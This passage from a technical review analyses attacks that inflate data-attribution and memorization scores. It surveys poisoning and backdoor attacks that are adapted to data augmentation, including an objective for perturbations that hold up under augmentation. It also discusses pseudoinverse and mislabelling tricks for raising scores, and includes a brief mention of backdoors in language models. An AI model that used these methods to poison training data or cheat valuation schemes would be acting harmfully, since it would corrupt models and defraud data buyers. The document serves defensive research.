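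The appendix doesn't report repeated runs either. One share per condition is weak evidence, given the randomness of training that Mlodozeniec and colleagues stress. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the changes in settings (a) and (d), because they are large and both attacks moved in the same direction in each setting. However, the two attacks don't confirm the result independently if they used the same honest images, copies and random seeds. For setting (c), a small change in a single run could hide a modest effect in either direction.

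Perhaps the most important missing detail is whether the attacker accounted for augmentation. In the Shadow Attack, the provider imitates the training procedure, which would naturally include the augmentation. If the imitation models used the same crops and rotations, the fall in setting (a) shows how augmentation affects an informed attacker. If they didn't, part of the fall may come from a mismatch that the attacker could fix by training better imitations.

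In the Outlier Attack, the provider queries the model from the first round, so the corresponding question is whether the developer had already used augmentation then. Results from Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues give little reason to expect augmentation to make that model harder to confuse. They attacked networks trained with flips, crops, rotations and colour changes, using the networks' own gradients. More frequent augmentation made the networks more vulnerable to attacks with 100 steps, but not to attacks with ten. The Outlier Attack uses queries instead of gradients, so the result may not carry over exactly.

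Wang and colleagues have published their implementation, which provides a starting point for repeating the test. There seems to have been little interest so far. Gao and colleagues noted in 2026 that research on attribution rarely considers participants who manipulate their scores while keeping the model useful.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A better test would vary the model and the attribution method independently. On MNIST, the developer could train a logistic regression and a convolutional network, then score each with both influence functions and TRAK. If augmentation lowers the manipulated share for logistic regression under both methods, the model is responsible, but if the share falls only with influence functions, the attribution method is responsible. Adding a logistic regression on CIFAR-10 would show how much the result depends on the data.

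Every model should then train on several versions of the dataset:

- the original images alone
- the originals with exact duplicates
- the originals with cropped copies
- the originals with affinely transformed copies

The last three should have the same number of copies per original, and all four should get the same number of training updates. Exact duplicates change the competition for places but give the model no new content to learn from, so any difference between duplicates and crops must come from the cropping. A further run with more copies per original would test whether the manipulated plain images lose their places only because more images are competing for them.

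To test whether the copies give manipulated images a useful second chance at the $k$ places, the developer can score each trained model twice, first ranking only the plain images and then ranking all versions. If the share for ResNet-18 rises even when only plain images are ranked, the copies can't account for the extra places, so the cause must be how augmentation changed the model. If the share rises only when the copies are included, the second chance is the better explanation.

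To test whether the perturbation survives a transformation, an experimenter can compare two conditions. In the first, the copies are made from the manipulated images, as in the original test. In the second, the experimenter makes the copies from the same images before manipulation and places them beside the manipulated plain versions. A real developer couldn't run the second condition because it never sees the clean images. If both conditions give the same share, the perturbations in the copies contribute nothing. If clean copies lower the share, the perturbation survives the crop or rotation.

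Each of these conditions needs a matching run with the provider's 100 images left unmanipulated, to give a proper inflation ratio and prevent changes in honest shares from being mistaken for changes in the attack. The experimenter should also record the loss on manipulated and honest images after training, to test the explanation based on how well each model fits them.

The credit rules should be compared separately, which requires no extra training. Using the same scores, the developer can pay for every version in the top $k$, pay each original at most once, or average the scores over versions before ranking. Averaging should weaken a perturbation that works in only one position, since one high score is no longer enough to place an image in the top $k$. Cohen and Giryes averaged gradients over 128 random transformations of each image, so averaging is practical for small models. It could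 also disadvantage honest images whose versions score differently.

The attribution methods' own hyperparameters also need care. Wang et al. (2025), in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, found that choosing them is a neglected problem, and analysed the regularisation term that many influence-function methods rely on, such as the constant a developer adds to the Hessian. Augmentation changes the Hessian, so a constant that is negligible for the plain dataset might not be negligible for the augmented one. The paper offers a way to choose the value without retraining. A fair comparison could use this procedure in every condition, then check that the result holds for somewhat larger and smaller values.

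The number of runs is manageable for small models. Two models on MNIST, four datasets, three versions of the provider's images (unmanipulated, Shadow and Outlier) and ten repetitions require 240 trained models, and both attribution methods can use the same models. The clean-copy condition requires more, as does TRAK if it averages each score over several models. Each repetition should use a new random seed and a different set of 100 provider images, because some images may be easier to manipulate than others. Within a repetition, using the same seed and honest images across conditions would remove much of the noise from the comparison.

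Finally, the test should include an attacker who knows about the augmentation. For the Shadow Attack, this means training the imitation models on transformed images and choosing perturbations that raise the average score over random transformations $T$:

$$\sum_{m=1}^{50}\;\sum_{v\in V'}\;\sum_{z\in\tilde A}\mathbb E_T\big[\tau(Tz,v;\theta_m)\big]$$

In the six-pixel example, such an attacker would look for a coarser pattern that still works after a shift, instead of the fine alternating one. The search takes more computation, because each step must test several transformations, but it requires no more access than the original attack. For the Outlier Attack, the provider would submit rotated and cropped versions of each altered photograph to the developer's model and keep only changes that lower its confidence in most of them. If augmentation still halves the share for logistic regression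 against these attackers, it offers some real protection there. If the share rises back towards 5% or 6%, the original result mostly reflected an attacker who hadn't prepared for augmentation.

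## What research on data poisoning shows about augmentation as a defence

Researchers who study data poisoning have already tested attackers who prepare for augmentation. Data poisoning means altering training data to change how the trained model behaves. In a targeted attack, the poisoner wants the model to misclassify one specific picture. In a backdoor attack, the poisoner adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some training images so that the model later misclassifies any picture that carries it. Many of these attacks, like the Shadow and Outlier Attacks, change photographs slightly and keep the correct labels.

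### Older attacks under crops and flips

Several well-known poisoning attacks first succeeded against networks trained without augmentation. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) rebuilt four of them in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, using set-ups close to the originals, and ran 100 trials of each on CIFAR-10. They then added horizontal flips and random crops.

| Attack | What the poisoner does | Success in original set-up | Success with augmentation |
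|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | Gives the poisoned images nearly the same internal features as the target | 92% | 51% |
| Convex polytope | Surrounds the target's features with those of several poisoned images | 88% | 12% |
| Clean-label backdoor | Makes images hard to classify, then adds the trigger | 86% | 1% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | Gives the poisoned images the features of images with the trigger | 69% | 11% |

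The main text gives 19% instead of 12% for the convex polytope attack, which is still a steep fall.

The figures for feature collision and convex polytope reflect a different training algorithm as well as augmentation. With the original algorithm, feature collision succeeded in 42% of trials and convex polytope in 37%. Schwarzschild and colleagues also rescaled the pixel values for feature collision and the clean-label backdoor. The comparison for the hidden-trigger backdoor best isolates the effect of augmentation, because its original set-up already used the same algorithm and rescaling.

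Even in the hidden-trigger test by Schwarzschild and colleagues, it isn't clear that the crops damaged the perturbations. They describe adding augmentation to pre-training, but the hidden-trigger images enter only later, when the developer retrains the last layer. If that retraining used no crops, the attack failed because the augmented pre-training had changed the network. In the ResNet-18 test of credit inflation, a changed network may have helped the attacker, whose share of the credit rose.

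Like the Outlier Attack, the clean-label backdoor begins by perturbing a correctly labelled image to raise the model's loss on it. This makes the image harder to classify, so the network is more likely to rely on the 3-by-3-pixel patch that the poisoner then puts in the lower right corner. The fall from 86% to 1% does not show that augmentation would also defeat the Outlier Attack. A flip moves the patch to the other corner and a crop can remove it, so the backdoor could fail while the images stayed as hard to classify as before, which is all the Outlier Attack needs.

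### Poisons designed for augmentation

Later poisoners included the crops and flips in their calculations. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, start with the gradient that the target image would produce if it carried the wrong label. Training on that mislabelled image would teach the network the mistake, but the poisoner can't insert it. Instead, the poisoner perturbs correctly labelled images from the wrong class until their combined gradient points in the same direction. If $v_{\text{adv}}$ is the target with the wrong label and $\tilde z_i$ are the perturbed images, the poisoner maximises

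$$\frac{\nabla L(v_{\text{adv}},\theta)^\top\sum_i\nabla L(\tilde z_i,\theta)}{\big\|\nabla L(v_{\text{adv}},\theta)\big\|\;\big\|\sum_i\nabla L(\tilde z_i,\theta)\big\|}$$

The numerator is a sum of gradient dot products, the same score that the Shadow Attack raises for correctly labelled validation images. Dividing by the gradients' lengths leaves only their direction. The two attacks are similar enough that this experiment is useful evidence about an augmentation-aware Shadow Attack.

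Geiping and colleagues perturbed 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, changing each pixel by at most 16 of its 255 brightness levels. They tested ten combinations of target and poison, each on eight newly trained ResNet-18 networks. The attack always succeeded when neither the poisoner nor the developer used augmentation. When only the developer used it, the success rate fell to 32.5%, with a standard error of about 12 percentage points. When the poisoner also applied random shifts, crops and flips while designing the perturbations, it rose to 91.25%.

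The preparation took little compute because the poisoner draws only one random transformation per image at each step of the search. The poisoner then works out how to change the original pixels so that the transformed image has the desired gradient. Over 250 steps, the perturbation has to work in many positions. A Shadow attacker could use the same method to approximate the average over transformations.

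### Stronger augmentation and its cost

*Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2020) tested methods that change images more than cropping does. Besides Mixup, it tested CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image onto another and mixes the labels in proportion to the areas. It also tested a variant of MaxUp that makes several copies of an image, blanks out different patches in each, and trains on the copy with the highest loss.

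Borgnia and colleagues tested a backdoor that used a 4-by-4-pixel patch on CIFAR-10 images. When every training image in the target class carried the patch, the attack always succeeded, with or without Mixup. CutMix reduced the success rate to 36% and raised accuracy on clean images from 85% to 94%. They suggest that Mixup leaves the whole patch visible in the blended image, whereas CutMix can cut it apart.

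They then attacked ResNet-18 networks with Witches' Brew. The adapted attacker designed its perturbations on a network trained with the developer's augmentation.

| Developer's augmentation | Success, unadapted attack | Success, adapted attack | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops only | 90% | 90% | 92.1% |
| Mixup | 45% | 72% | 91.5% |
| Mixup of four images | 5% | 55% | 87.5% |
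| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.6% |
| MaxUp with blanked patches | 5% | 20% | 86.1% |

Flips and crops, the augmentation most like the one Wang and colleagues tested, are the baseline here, and the attack succeeded against them nine times out of ten. Mixup halved that success rate, but adapting the attack restored more than half of the loss. MaxUp held up best but lowered accuracy by six percentage points, so the paper's title fits Mixup and CutMix better than it fits the strongest defence. Against CutMix, adaptation appeared to lower the attack's success rate from 75% to 60%, but each figure here averages 20 runs, so the drop is too small to show that adaptation hurt the attacker. Borgnia and colleagues plausibly suggest that adaptation might not help because the attacker can't know in advance where CutMix will place its rectangle.

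*DP-InstaHide* (2021) then added random noise to augmentation, which gives a provable limit, based on differential privacy, on how much any one example can change the trained model. This helps against a poisoner, who needs a large change. It wouldn't cap a provider's share under the top-$k$ rule, because the highest scores earn payment however small they are.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work again shows a defence followed by an attack adapted to it. *ARMOR* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies "unlearnable examples", photographs to which their owners add faint noise so that nobody can train a good model on them. The noise makes the network's loss on each photograph very low, so the network learns little from the photographs. A wide ResNet reached 21.4% accuracy when trained on protected CIFAR-10 images and 95.5% when trained on unprotected ones. An automatically chosen mix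 of augmentations raised the accuracy with protected images to 66.1%. Gong and colleagues then designed noise to withstand augmentation, which lowered accuracy by up to 60% more than earlier methods did. The photographs' owners don't need to know the other party's network or augmentation, because they design the noise using a substitute for each. A credit-seeking provider who doesn't know which crops the developer uses might do the same.

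Augmentation still helps against a simple trigger. In *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026), the poisoner put a small L-shaped mark on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images. The mark always appeared in the same place without augmentation, and augmentation significantly helped the developer. Results for text are less encouraging. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on language models that survived 11 defences applied to the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every sample.

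Surveys differ on how reliable augmentation is as a defence. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists Mixup and CutMix as ways to dilute triggers, based on Borgnia and colleagues' results. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (2026) calls the way poisoning attacks react to augmentation "unpredictable". That description also fits credit inflation, which showed opposite results on logistic regression and ResNet-18.

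### Memorization and membership inference

Augmentation may also help by stopping a model from memorising individual examples. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) notes that memorisation disproportionately affects outliers and rare examples. These also tend to have large influence scores, and Cohen and Giryes used self-influence to detect membership in the training set. If augmentation hid outliers from membership inference, it might also reduce their influence scores.

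The evidence on membership inference is mixed. Kaya and Dumitras (2021), in *When Does Data Augmentation Help With Membership Inference Attacks?*, tested seven augmentation mechanisms on three image tasks. According to their conference slides, no mechanism tuned to improve accuracy cut the risk of membership inference by more than half. Much more intense augmentation cut it by 85% to 100% when they allowed accuracy to fall by up to 25%. Random cropping and blanking out patches worked best. Intense augmentation had a similar effect to training for less time.

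The effect of augmentation also depends on what the attacker measures. *How Does Data Augmentation Affect Privacy in Machine Learning?* (2020) compared two attacks that guess whether an image was in the training set of a wide ResNet. The attack that used only the loss on the plain image was right 62.9% of the time without augmentation and 61.9% with it. The attack that used the losses on all the transformed copies was right 70.1% of the time against the augmented network, though this advantage shrank as the number of copies grew. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) also found that training on shifted images strengthened attacks that query shifted copies, even though the network generalised better. The network had learned to recognise each training image in all its positions, which gave the attacker more to detect.

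*Membership-Doctor* (2022) reports more favourable results for augmentation. On CIFAR-100, attack accuracy fell from 97.5% without augmentation to 89.3% with simple transformations and 71.0% with random ones. Using transformed copies helped the attacker slightly, but overall leakage stayed below that of networks trained without augmentation. Different starting points may explain part of the disagreement, because 97.5% attack accuracy points to severe overfitting, which gives augmentation more to correct.

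Even a large fall in membership risk wouldn't guarantee lower scores for outliers, because these accuracies are averages over many images, while payment depends on the top 0.9% of scores. If intense augmentation works like shorter training, the model fits outliers less well and their gradients are larger, which could also explain why the manipulated share rose on ResNet-18. A developer could therefore make outliers harder to detect while increasing the scores of the providers who supplied them.

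### A rank is easier to reach than a wrong prediction

A targeted poisoner succeeds only if the model makes one particular mistake. Suppose changing the prediction requires shifting the target's log-odds by 4, and the poisoned images would shift them by 6. Augmentation that halves this effect leaves a shift of 3, so the attack fails completely.

A credit-seeker loses much less when the effect is halved. In the earlier normal-distribution example, a provider whose scores are 50% more spread out than everyone else's gets more than six times the ordinary share. If augmentation halves the extra spread to 25%, the provider still gets about 3.2 times the ordinary share. So even when the success rate falls from 100% to 32.5%, the perturbation may keep much of its strength, and a credit-seeker may still make a good profit.

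How often a poisoning attack succeeds can depend heavily on the attacker's goal. Geiping and colleagues uploaded a poisoned dataset to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains models for its customers. The wrong label was among the model's top five predictions for the target in all five runs, but it was the top prediction in only one.

The poisoner also has to overcome the influence of the unpoisoned data. Borgnia and colleagues describe targeted poisoning as drawing an irregular boundary around one image, so that the network assigns it to the wrong class while classifying its neighbours correctly. Augmentation fills in the space between training images, which makes such boundaries harder to maintain. A credit-seeker doesn't need one, because a correctly labelled photograph of a cat can get a high attribution score for pushing the model in the same direction as the other cat photographs.

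A poison acts only through training. If the developer transforms every image afresh each time it is used, the network may rarely train on the perturbation in its original position. But an attribution method also uses the training image directly to compute the score. If the developer scores the untransformed files, the perturbation may also affect the score, and it will be in exactly the position the attacker designed it for.

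In Witches' Brew, the attacker poisons 500 images, 1% of the training set, and only their combined gradient has to point in the intended direction. If a crop spoils some of the images, the others can compensate. The developer is better placed against a credit-seeker in this respect, because under the top-$k$ rule each image has to rank in the top $k$ on its own to earn credit.

### Where random transformation should help

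The poisoning results suggest that augmentation should work best against perturbations that depend on a fixed position in the image. The clearest example is a small mark in one corner, and fine pixel noise designed without accounting for augmentation is probably another. The drop in the manipulated share for logistic regression is consistent with this.

Augmentation should help less when the whole picture is unusual. A strange pose or heavy blur survives a crop or a small rotation, as does a broad change in lighting unless the developer also varies brightness. An attacker could look for such changes, although they are harder to keep small enough to escape notice. Perturbations optimised over random transformations are also likely to survive, as the recovery from 32.5% to 91.25% shows for a related objective.

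None of these poisoning or privacy experiments measures a provider's share of credit, and Wang and colleagues' results don't show how well a provider could inflate its share if it prepared for augmentation. Witches' Brew gives reason to doubt that the protection they found for logistic regression would hold against such a provider. However, Witches' Brew tested deep networks, and a linear model may offer fewer patterns that work in every position.

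Mixup, CutMix and MaxUp might work better than crops against a credit-seeker who has prepared for augmentation, since each somewhat limited the adapted version of Witches' Brew. But they could also leave hard images with larger gradients. If the developer splits the credit for each blended image, a manipulated photograph could earn money for honest providers, or take some of the credit their photographs had earned.

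## Raising memorization scores with transformed images

The attacks on payment described so far kept the altered photographs looking ordinary. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi, 2025) drops that requirement. Its seller wants to raise a score for how far a network has memorised a photograph, and may make the photograph unrecognisable but must keep its label. The networks tested were trained with data augmentation, so the study also gives some evidence on whether such an attack still works with augmentation.

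### What the score measures

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, compare networks that trained on an example with networks that did not. For an image $x_i$ with label $y_i$, the label memorization score is

$$\text{mem}(i)=\Pr[h(x_i)=y_i\mid i\text{ in training}]-\Pr[h(x_i)=y_i\mid i\text{ left out}]$$

where $h$ is the trained network and the probability covers the randomness of training. Suppose networks recognise an odd photograph of a bee 95% of the time if they trained on it and 20% of the time if they didn't. Its score is 0.75. A typical bee might get 99% and 97%, for a score of 0.02. This is a leave-one-out score for the example's effect on itself, with accuracy in place of the loss, and therefore a form of self-influence.

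Large networks usually fit almost all their training data, so the first probability is close to 1 and the score is roughly the chance that a network misclassifies the image without training on it. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) argues for this reason that the score really measures generalization. A seller can therefore get a high score with any image whose label a network can learn but could not have predicted.

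The argument for paying by this score is based on the value of rare examples. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) proposes that when a dataset has many unusual cases, a model has to memorize them to predict similar cases well. Feldman and Zhang tested this on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. About 32% of the training images had scores of at least 0.3, and removing them lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for the same number of random images. Do and colleagues add that the score needs no validation set, so the buyer and seller don't have to agree on one.

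These results support only a modest premium for memorised images, which as a group were worth about 30% more than random ones. Prices proportional to the score would differ many times over. Feldman and Zhang also found that the images with scores near 1 were a mixture of unusual, ambiguous and mislabelled ones. They found 1,641 pairs in which a memorised training image clearly improved the prediction for a test image of the same class, although roughly 400,000 ImageNet training images score above the 0.3 threshold. A larger test set would reveal more pairs, but a high score is weak evidence that a particular image is useful.

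### Cheaper substitutes

Estimating the score directly for 50,000 images would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each network on a random 70% of the data, then compared the networks trained with an image to those trained without it. This uses every network to estimate every image's score, but Feldman and Zhang still trained 4,000 networks for CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for ImageNet. Retraining only the last layer was 720 times faster but found only 38 CIFAR-100 images with scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 for the full method.

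*Scalability of memorization-based machine unlearning* calls the calculation notoriously time-consuming, and researchers have looked for proxies that need fewer models. Do and colleagues attacked three:

- Loss curvature measures how sharply the loss bends as the pixels change.
- Learning events track how quickly a network learns an image, for example through its average confidence in the correct label over all passes through the data.
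- The privacy risk score is the estimated probability that an image was in the training set, taken from a membership inference attack.

A newer proxy, which Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues propose in *Towards Memorization Estimation*, adds up an image's loss over the whole of training.

### Four ways to alter an image

Do and colleagues compared four ways of altering an image while keeping its original label. The first replaces the image with a picture from another dataset, such as an item of clothing in place of a handwritten digit. The second replaces the image with its pseudoinverse. The third changes pixels one at a time to maximise the Wasserstein distance from the original, a measure of how much brightness would have to move to turn one image into the other. The fourth uses DeepFool to make a minimal change.

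The pseudoinverse extends the matrix inverse to matrices that don't have one. Any image can be written as a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. In a photograph, the strongest patterns usually hold the broad areas of light and dark, and the weakest hold fine detail and noise. The pseudoinverse replaces each nonzero strength $\sigma$ with $1/\sigma$ and swaps rows with columns. If an image has three patterns with strengths 10, 1 and 0.1, the weakest accounts for 0.01% of the sum of squared pixel values before the operation and 99% after it. For colour images, Do and colleagues apply the operation to each colour channel separately, then rescale the result so that the pixel values don't become too small for the network to learn from.

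They chose the pseudoinverse because inversion is very sensitive to small changes. Changing 0.01 to 0.001, for example, raises the inverse from 100 to 1,000. The pseudoinverse is also easy to compute from the image alone, so the seller needs no imitation models or queries to the developer's model.

### How far the scores rose

The main measure is the expected attack advantage, the average score of the altered images minus the average score of unaltered ones. The published tables also have a "None" row for unaltered images, whose advantage should be zero by definition. The row contains positive numbers, which appear to be the unaltered images' own scores. A separate table of raw curvature scores supports this reading, because adding the "None" figure to the advantage gives roughly the raw score of the altered images.

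The label memorization results for VGG-11, a convolutional network, are below. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset | Score of unaltered images | Pseudoinverse advantage, 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| SVHN | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.09 |

When ten images were altered, the pseudoinverse images scored about 0.65 on every dataset and were about equally hard to predict. Their advantage over unaltered images was smallest on CIFAR-10 because ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs had higher scores to begin with than those in the other datasets.

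The advantage per image falls as the seller alters more images, probably because a network can learn to classify a left-out image from the similar ones that remain. The seller's total can still grow. If payment were proportional to the score, altering ten MNIST digits would add 6.2 units to the seller's total, and altering 1,000 would add 200.

Short training may also keep the scores low. Do and colleagues trained for five passes through MNIST and ten through the other datasets, whereas Feldman and Zhang used 160 for CIFAR-100. In a test with 100 altered CIFAR-10 photographs, the published figures imply that ResNet-18 classified the pseudoinverse images correctly only about 13% of the time, averaged over the ten passes, compared with 10% for guessing. If a network never learns an image, that image's label memorization score is near zero.

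The proxies do not always reflect this distinction. In the same setting, the confidence proxy gave an advantage of 0.66 to pseudoinverse images and 0.61 to replacement images, but the label memorization advantages were 0.20 and 0.02. A replacement image might be a photo of a house number with the label "cat", and a network that fails to learn that label will have low confidence throughout training. A market that used the confidence proxy would therefore pay well for images that the network never learned. With longer training, the networks would probably learn the replacement images too, and the pseudoinverse might lose much of its lead in label memorization.

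The results for the privacy risk score are less convincing than Do and colleagues suggest. For ResNet-18 with 1,000 altered MNIST digits, the tables list 0.53 as both the unaltered score and the pseudoinverse advantage, which would add up to an impossible probability of 1.06. The two figures also match for the other two datasets in that test, and for every dataset and attack size with MobileNet-v2, a smaller network. These entries are most likely raw scores rather than advantages, which would mean the pseudoinverse had no effect on the privacy score in any of those tests.

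The confidence results extend to newer architectures. On ImageNet with a vision transformer, the confidence score was 0.02 for unaltered images and about 0.87 for pseudoinverse images. For news articles classified by BERT, a language model, Do and colleagues replaced each token's number in the vocabulary with its negative, which counts back from the end of the list. This turned each article into a series of unrelated tokens and raised the score from 0.04 to between 0.39 and 0.61.

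### What the theorem supports

Do and colleagues also offer a theorem, which they take to mean that a seller can always find new examples with high memorization scores if the training algorithm is very accurate but not stable. An algorithm is stable if changing one training example barely changes the probabilities of the models it could produce.

The proof shows only that one artificial algorithm is stable and has a low memorization score, yet is sometimes badly wrong. The algorithm splits its data into blocks and copies each block into its output with a small probability. The output is a rule that counts how many data points match the copied ones. When the algorithm copies a block, the count is large on the training data but zero on the wider population.

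One stable algorithm with poor accuracy doesn't show that accurate algorithms must memorize. If every picture shows a cat, a classifier that always answers "cat" is perfectly accurate. Its memorization scores are all zero, because no image that a seller adds will change its answer. Real image classifiers do memorize, but the evidence comes from experiments such as Feldman and Zhang's.

A stability guarantee does limit the memorization score. Under pure differential privacy with parameter $\varepsilon$, adding one example can raise the probability of any prediction by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$, so the score can't exceed $1-e^{-\varepsilon}$, which is about 0.095 for $\varepsilon=0.1$. But the limit applies equally to rare, useful photographs, which are supposed to score highly. Feldman and Zhang also warn that limiting memorization reduces accuracy most for under-represented groups.

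The link from the theorem to the pseudoinverse is even weaker. The theorem doesn't involve matrix inversion, and dividing the result by its norm removes the unlimited sensitivity that motivated the choice. For text, the replacement operation raised the scores even though it isn't especially sensitive, since changing a token's number by one changes the result by one. A simpler explanation fits both cases. The alteration destroys the features that networks normally use but keeps the label, so the network has to learn from scratch to pair the altered input with its label.

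Do and colleagues found that random noise raised curvature scores less than the pseudoinverse did. On CIFAR-10 with ten images, the scores were 0.13 for noise and 0.36 for the pseudoinverse. The scores evidently depend on the way in which an image is unusual, but this doesn't show that sensitivity is the cause, because the pseudoinverse differs from noise in other ways, including the structure it keeps from the original image.

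### Augmentation during training

Do and colleagues used "standard data augmentation" but don't specify the transformations. The attack worked despite this augmentation, but without a matching run on plain images, it is unclear whether augmentation weakened or strengthened it. Feldman and Zhang's networks, trained with random crops and flips, still memorized more than a third of CIFAR-100 at a memorization-score threshold of 0.25.

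Membership inference studies gave mixed evidence on whether augmentation raises or lowers memorization, and studies of memorization scores don't settle the question either. *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization* (2022) found that Feldman and Zhang's scores for 5,000 CIFAR-100 images were about the same with and without colour jitter. In *Unintended memorisation of unique features in neural networks* (2022), augmentation raised the average memorization of unique features planted in CIFAR-10 images from 0.018 to 0.13. The paper attributes the rise to repetition, since the transformed copies gave the network more chances to learn the feature.

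Crops and flips are unlikely to make a pseudoinverse image look normal, because the whole picture is strange. Mirroring it from left to right, for example, gives the pseudoinverse of the original photograph flipped from top to bottom. A network that has not trained on the image will probably still fail to predict its label, so augmentation can lower the image's memorization score mainly by making it harder to learn. That would raise the confidence proxy, which is higher for images that are hard to learn. The same augmentation could therefore protect a buyer who uses the full score but make one who uses the proxy pay more.

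### Why DeepFool failed when the Outlier Attack worked

DeepFool had almost no effect: on ResNet-18 with ten altered images, its advantage was between −0.03 and 0.01 for every dataset and proxy. With 100 altered images, the average altered image ranked near the middle of the dataset by curvature. Yet the Outlier Attack, which also uses small changes, raised a provider's share of the credit in every setting Wang and colleagues tested.

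The two searches stop at different points. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) searches for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between two classes, then adds 2% to make sure it crosses. The network is then about evenly split between the two labels. Wang and colleagues keep any change that raises the loss, up to a limit, so the network can end up confidently wrong.

On CIFAR-10 the changes also differ in size. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report average perturbations of 2% to 3% of the image's length as a vector of pixels. For ResNet-18, Wang and colleagues let each pixel value move by 0.1. If values run from 0 to 1 and every pixel moves, that is about 19% of the length of a typical photograph. Size can't be the whole explanation. For logistic regression on MNIST, where the Outlier Attack did best, each pixel moved by only 0.03, or about 9% of the length of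 a typical digit. DeepFool needed 11% to 20% to fool small networks on the same digits.

Retraining probably matters more. Do and colleagues compute DeepFool's changes on one trained network, but the scores come from training again on the altered data. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) explains that perturbations that stop at the boundary transfer less well to other models than those that continue towards a confident error. It also illustrates how a perturbation tuned to a complex model can fail on the same type of model trained on different data. A new network may therefore classify a cat photograph altered by DeepFool as easily as an ordinary one. Logistic regression reaches nearly the same solution each time it is trained, which would help explain why the Outlier Attack's inflation ratio was highest on logistic regression and lowest on ResNet-18.

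Do and colleagues also use a different measure, the average score of all altered images, which could miss extra spread in the scores that would raise compensation under a top-$k$ rule. By the normal-distribution approximation used earlier, the Outlier Attack needed only about 12% more spread for its result on ResNet-18. DeepFool might therefore look somewhat better if measured by compensation share.

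Do and colleagues also tried starting DeepFool from images the network was already unsure about. The scores rose slightly, but such images tend to score higher even when unaltered, so the gain may come from the choice of images. They tested DeepFool only on the proxies, so its effect on label memorization itself is unknown. A direct comparison would apply both perturbations, at several sizes, to the same images, then compute the memorization scores and the compensation share from the same retrained networks.

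### Would anyone buy these images?

The pseudoinverse images look like noise, so a buyer might throw them away. Do and colleagues argue that looking at an image reveals little about how much it helps a model. They cite dataset distillation, which compresses a training set into a few synthetic images that can look meaningless and still train a network well. They add that nobody can inspect millions of images by hand.

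The reply about scale is reasonable, but distilled images are a poor comparison because their makers optimise them to be useful. Do and colleagues don't show that pseudoinverse images help a model. ResNet-18's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 77.9% with 1,000 of them in the training set and 78.8% without them. That drop is too small to alert a buyer, but a buyer who paid extra for the images would get no visible benefit.

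Inspection can also be automated. A pseudoinverse normally contains negative values, which an ordinary image file can't store, so a seller would have to shift and round the values before delivery. A simple program could then flag pictures whose brightness patterns are unlike those of any photograph. A buyer who receives the unrounded values can undo the attack, because taking the pseudoinverse again returns the original image up to a change in brightness.

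DeepFool was the only one of the four alterations that kept the image looking natural, and it did not raise memorization scores. The experiments therefore do not show whether a seller can raise the scores with small changes to real photographs. But a seller may not need to change any pixels. Feldman and Zhang's highest-scoring images included ambiguous and mislabelled ones, so a seller could search its archive for confusing photographs or attach a few plausible wrong labels. A buyer who paid by memorization score would pay more for both kinds of image.

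## Inflating a participant's contribution in federated learning

In federated learning, only the provider sees the data, so a buyer cannot inspect it for strange-looking images before paying. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore et al., 2016) introduced this way of training so that models could learn from data on people's phones without anyone uploading it. In each round, a server sends the current model to the participants. Each participant trains the model on its own data and returns only an update, the change in the model's parameters. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to participants with more data, and applies the average to the model for the next round.

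Organisations with confidential records also use federated learning. *Benchmarking Robust Aggregation in Gradient Data Marketplaces* (Song, Galhotra and Mehnaz, 2025) describes a consortium in which ten competing pharmaceutical companies jointly trained a model on their private compound libraries. If such a group earns money from its model, it needs a way to divide the income, and every update gives a participant a chance to influence that division. When the training data are images, the server can't crop or rotate them as a defence, because it doesn't have them.

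### Scoring a participant's updates

The usual scores credit each participant as a whole instead of each training example. *A Principled Approach to Data Valuation for Federated Learning* (Wang, Rausch and colleagues, 2020) defines the federated Shapley value. In each round, the server applies the Data Shapley formula to that round's participants, and a participant's total is the sum over all rounds. $V(S)$ is the validation performance of the model that the server would get by averaging only the updates from the group $S$. The server already has these updates, so it can test any combination without retraining. With ten participants, there are 1,024 combinations per round. Leave-one-out takes less computation, because it only compares the average of all updates with the average that omits the participant's own.

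Neither score has a top-$k$ cut-off, and harmful effects count against a participant. A participant therefore can't gain from having large effects that are both helpful and harmful, whereas a provider using the Outlier Attack could.

Contribution scores can be very noisy even when nobody is cheating. *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo, Biczok and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that divided CIFAR-10 among five participants and randomized a growing fraction of their labels, from none for the first participant to all for the fifth. The first participant received 20.3% of the credit and the fifth 18.9% under an approximate Shapley value, and each figure varied by about three percentage points over ten repetitions.

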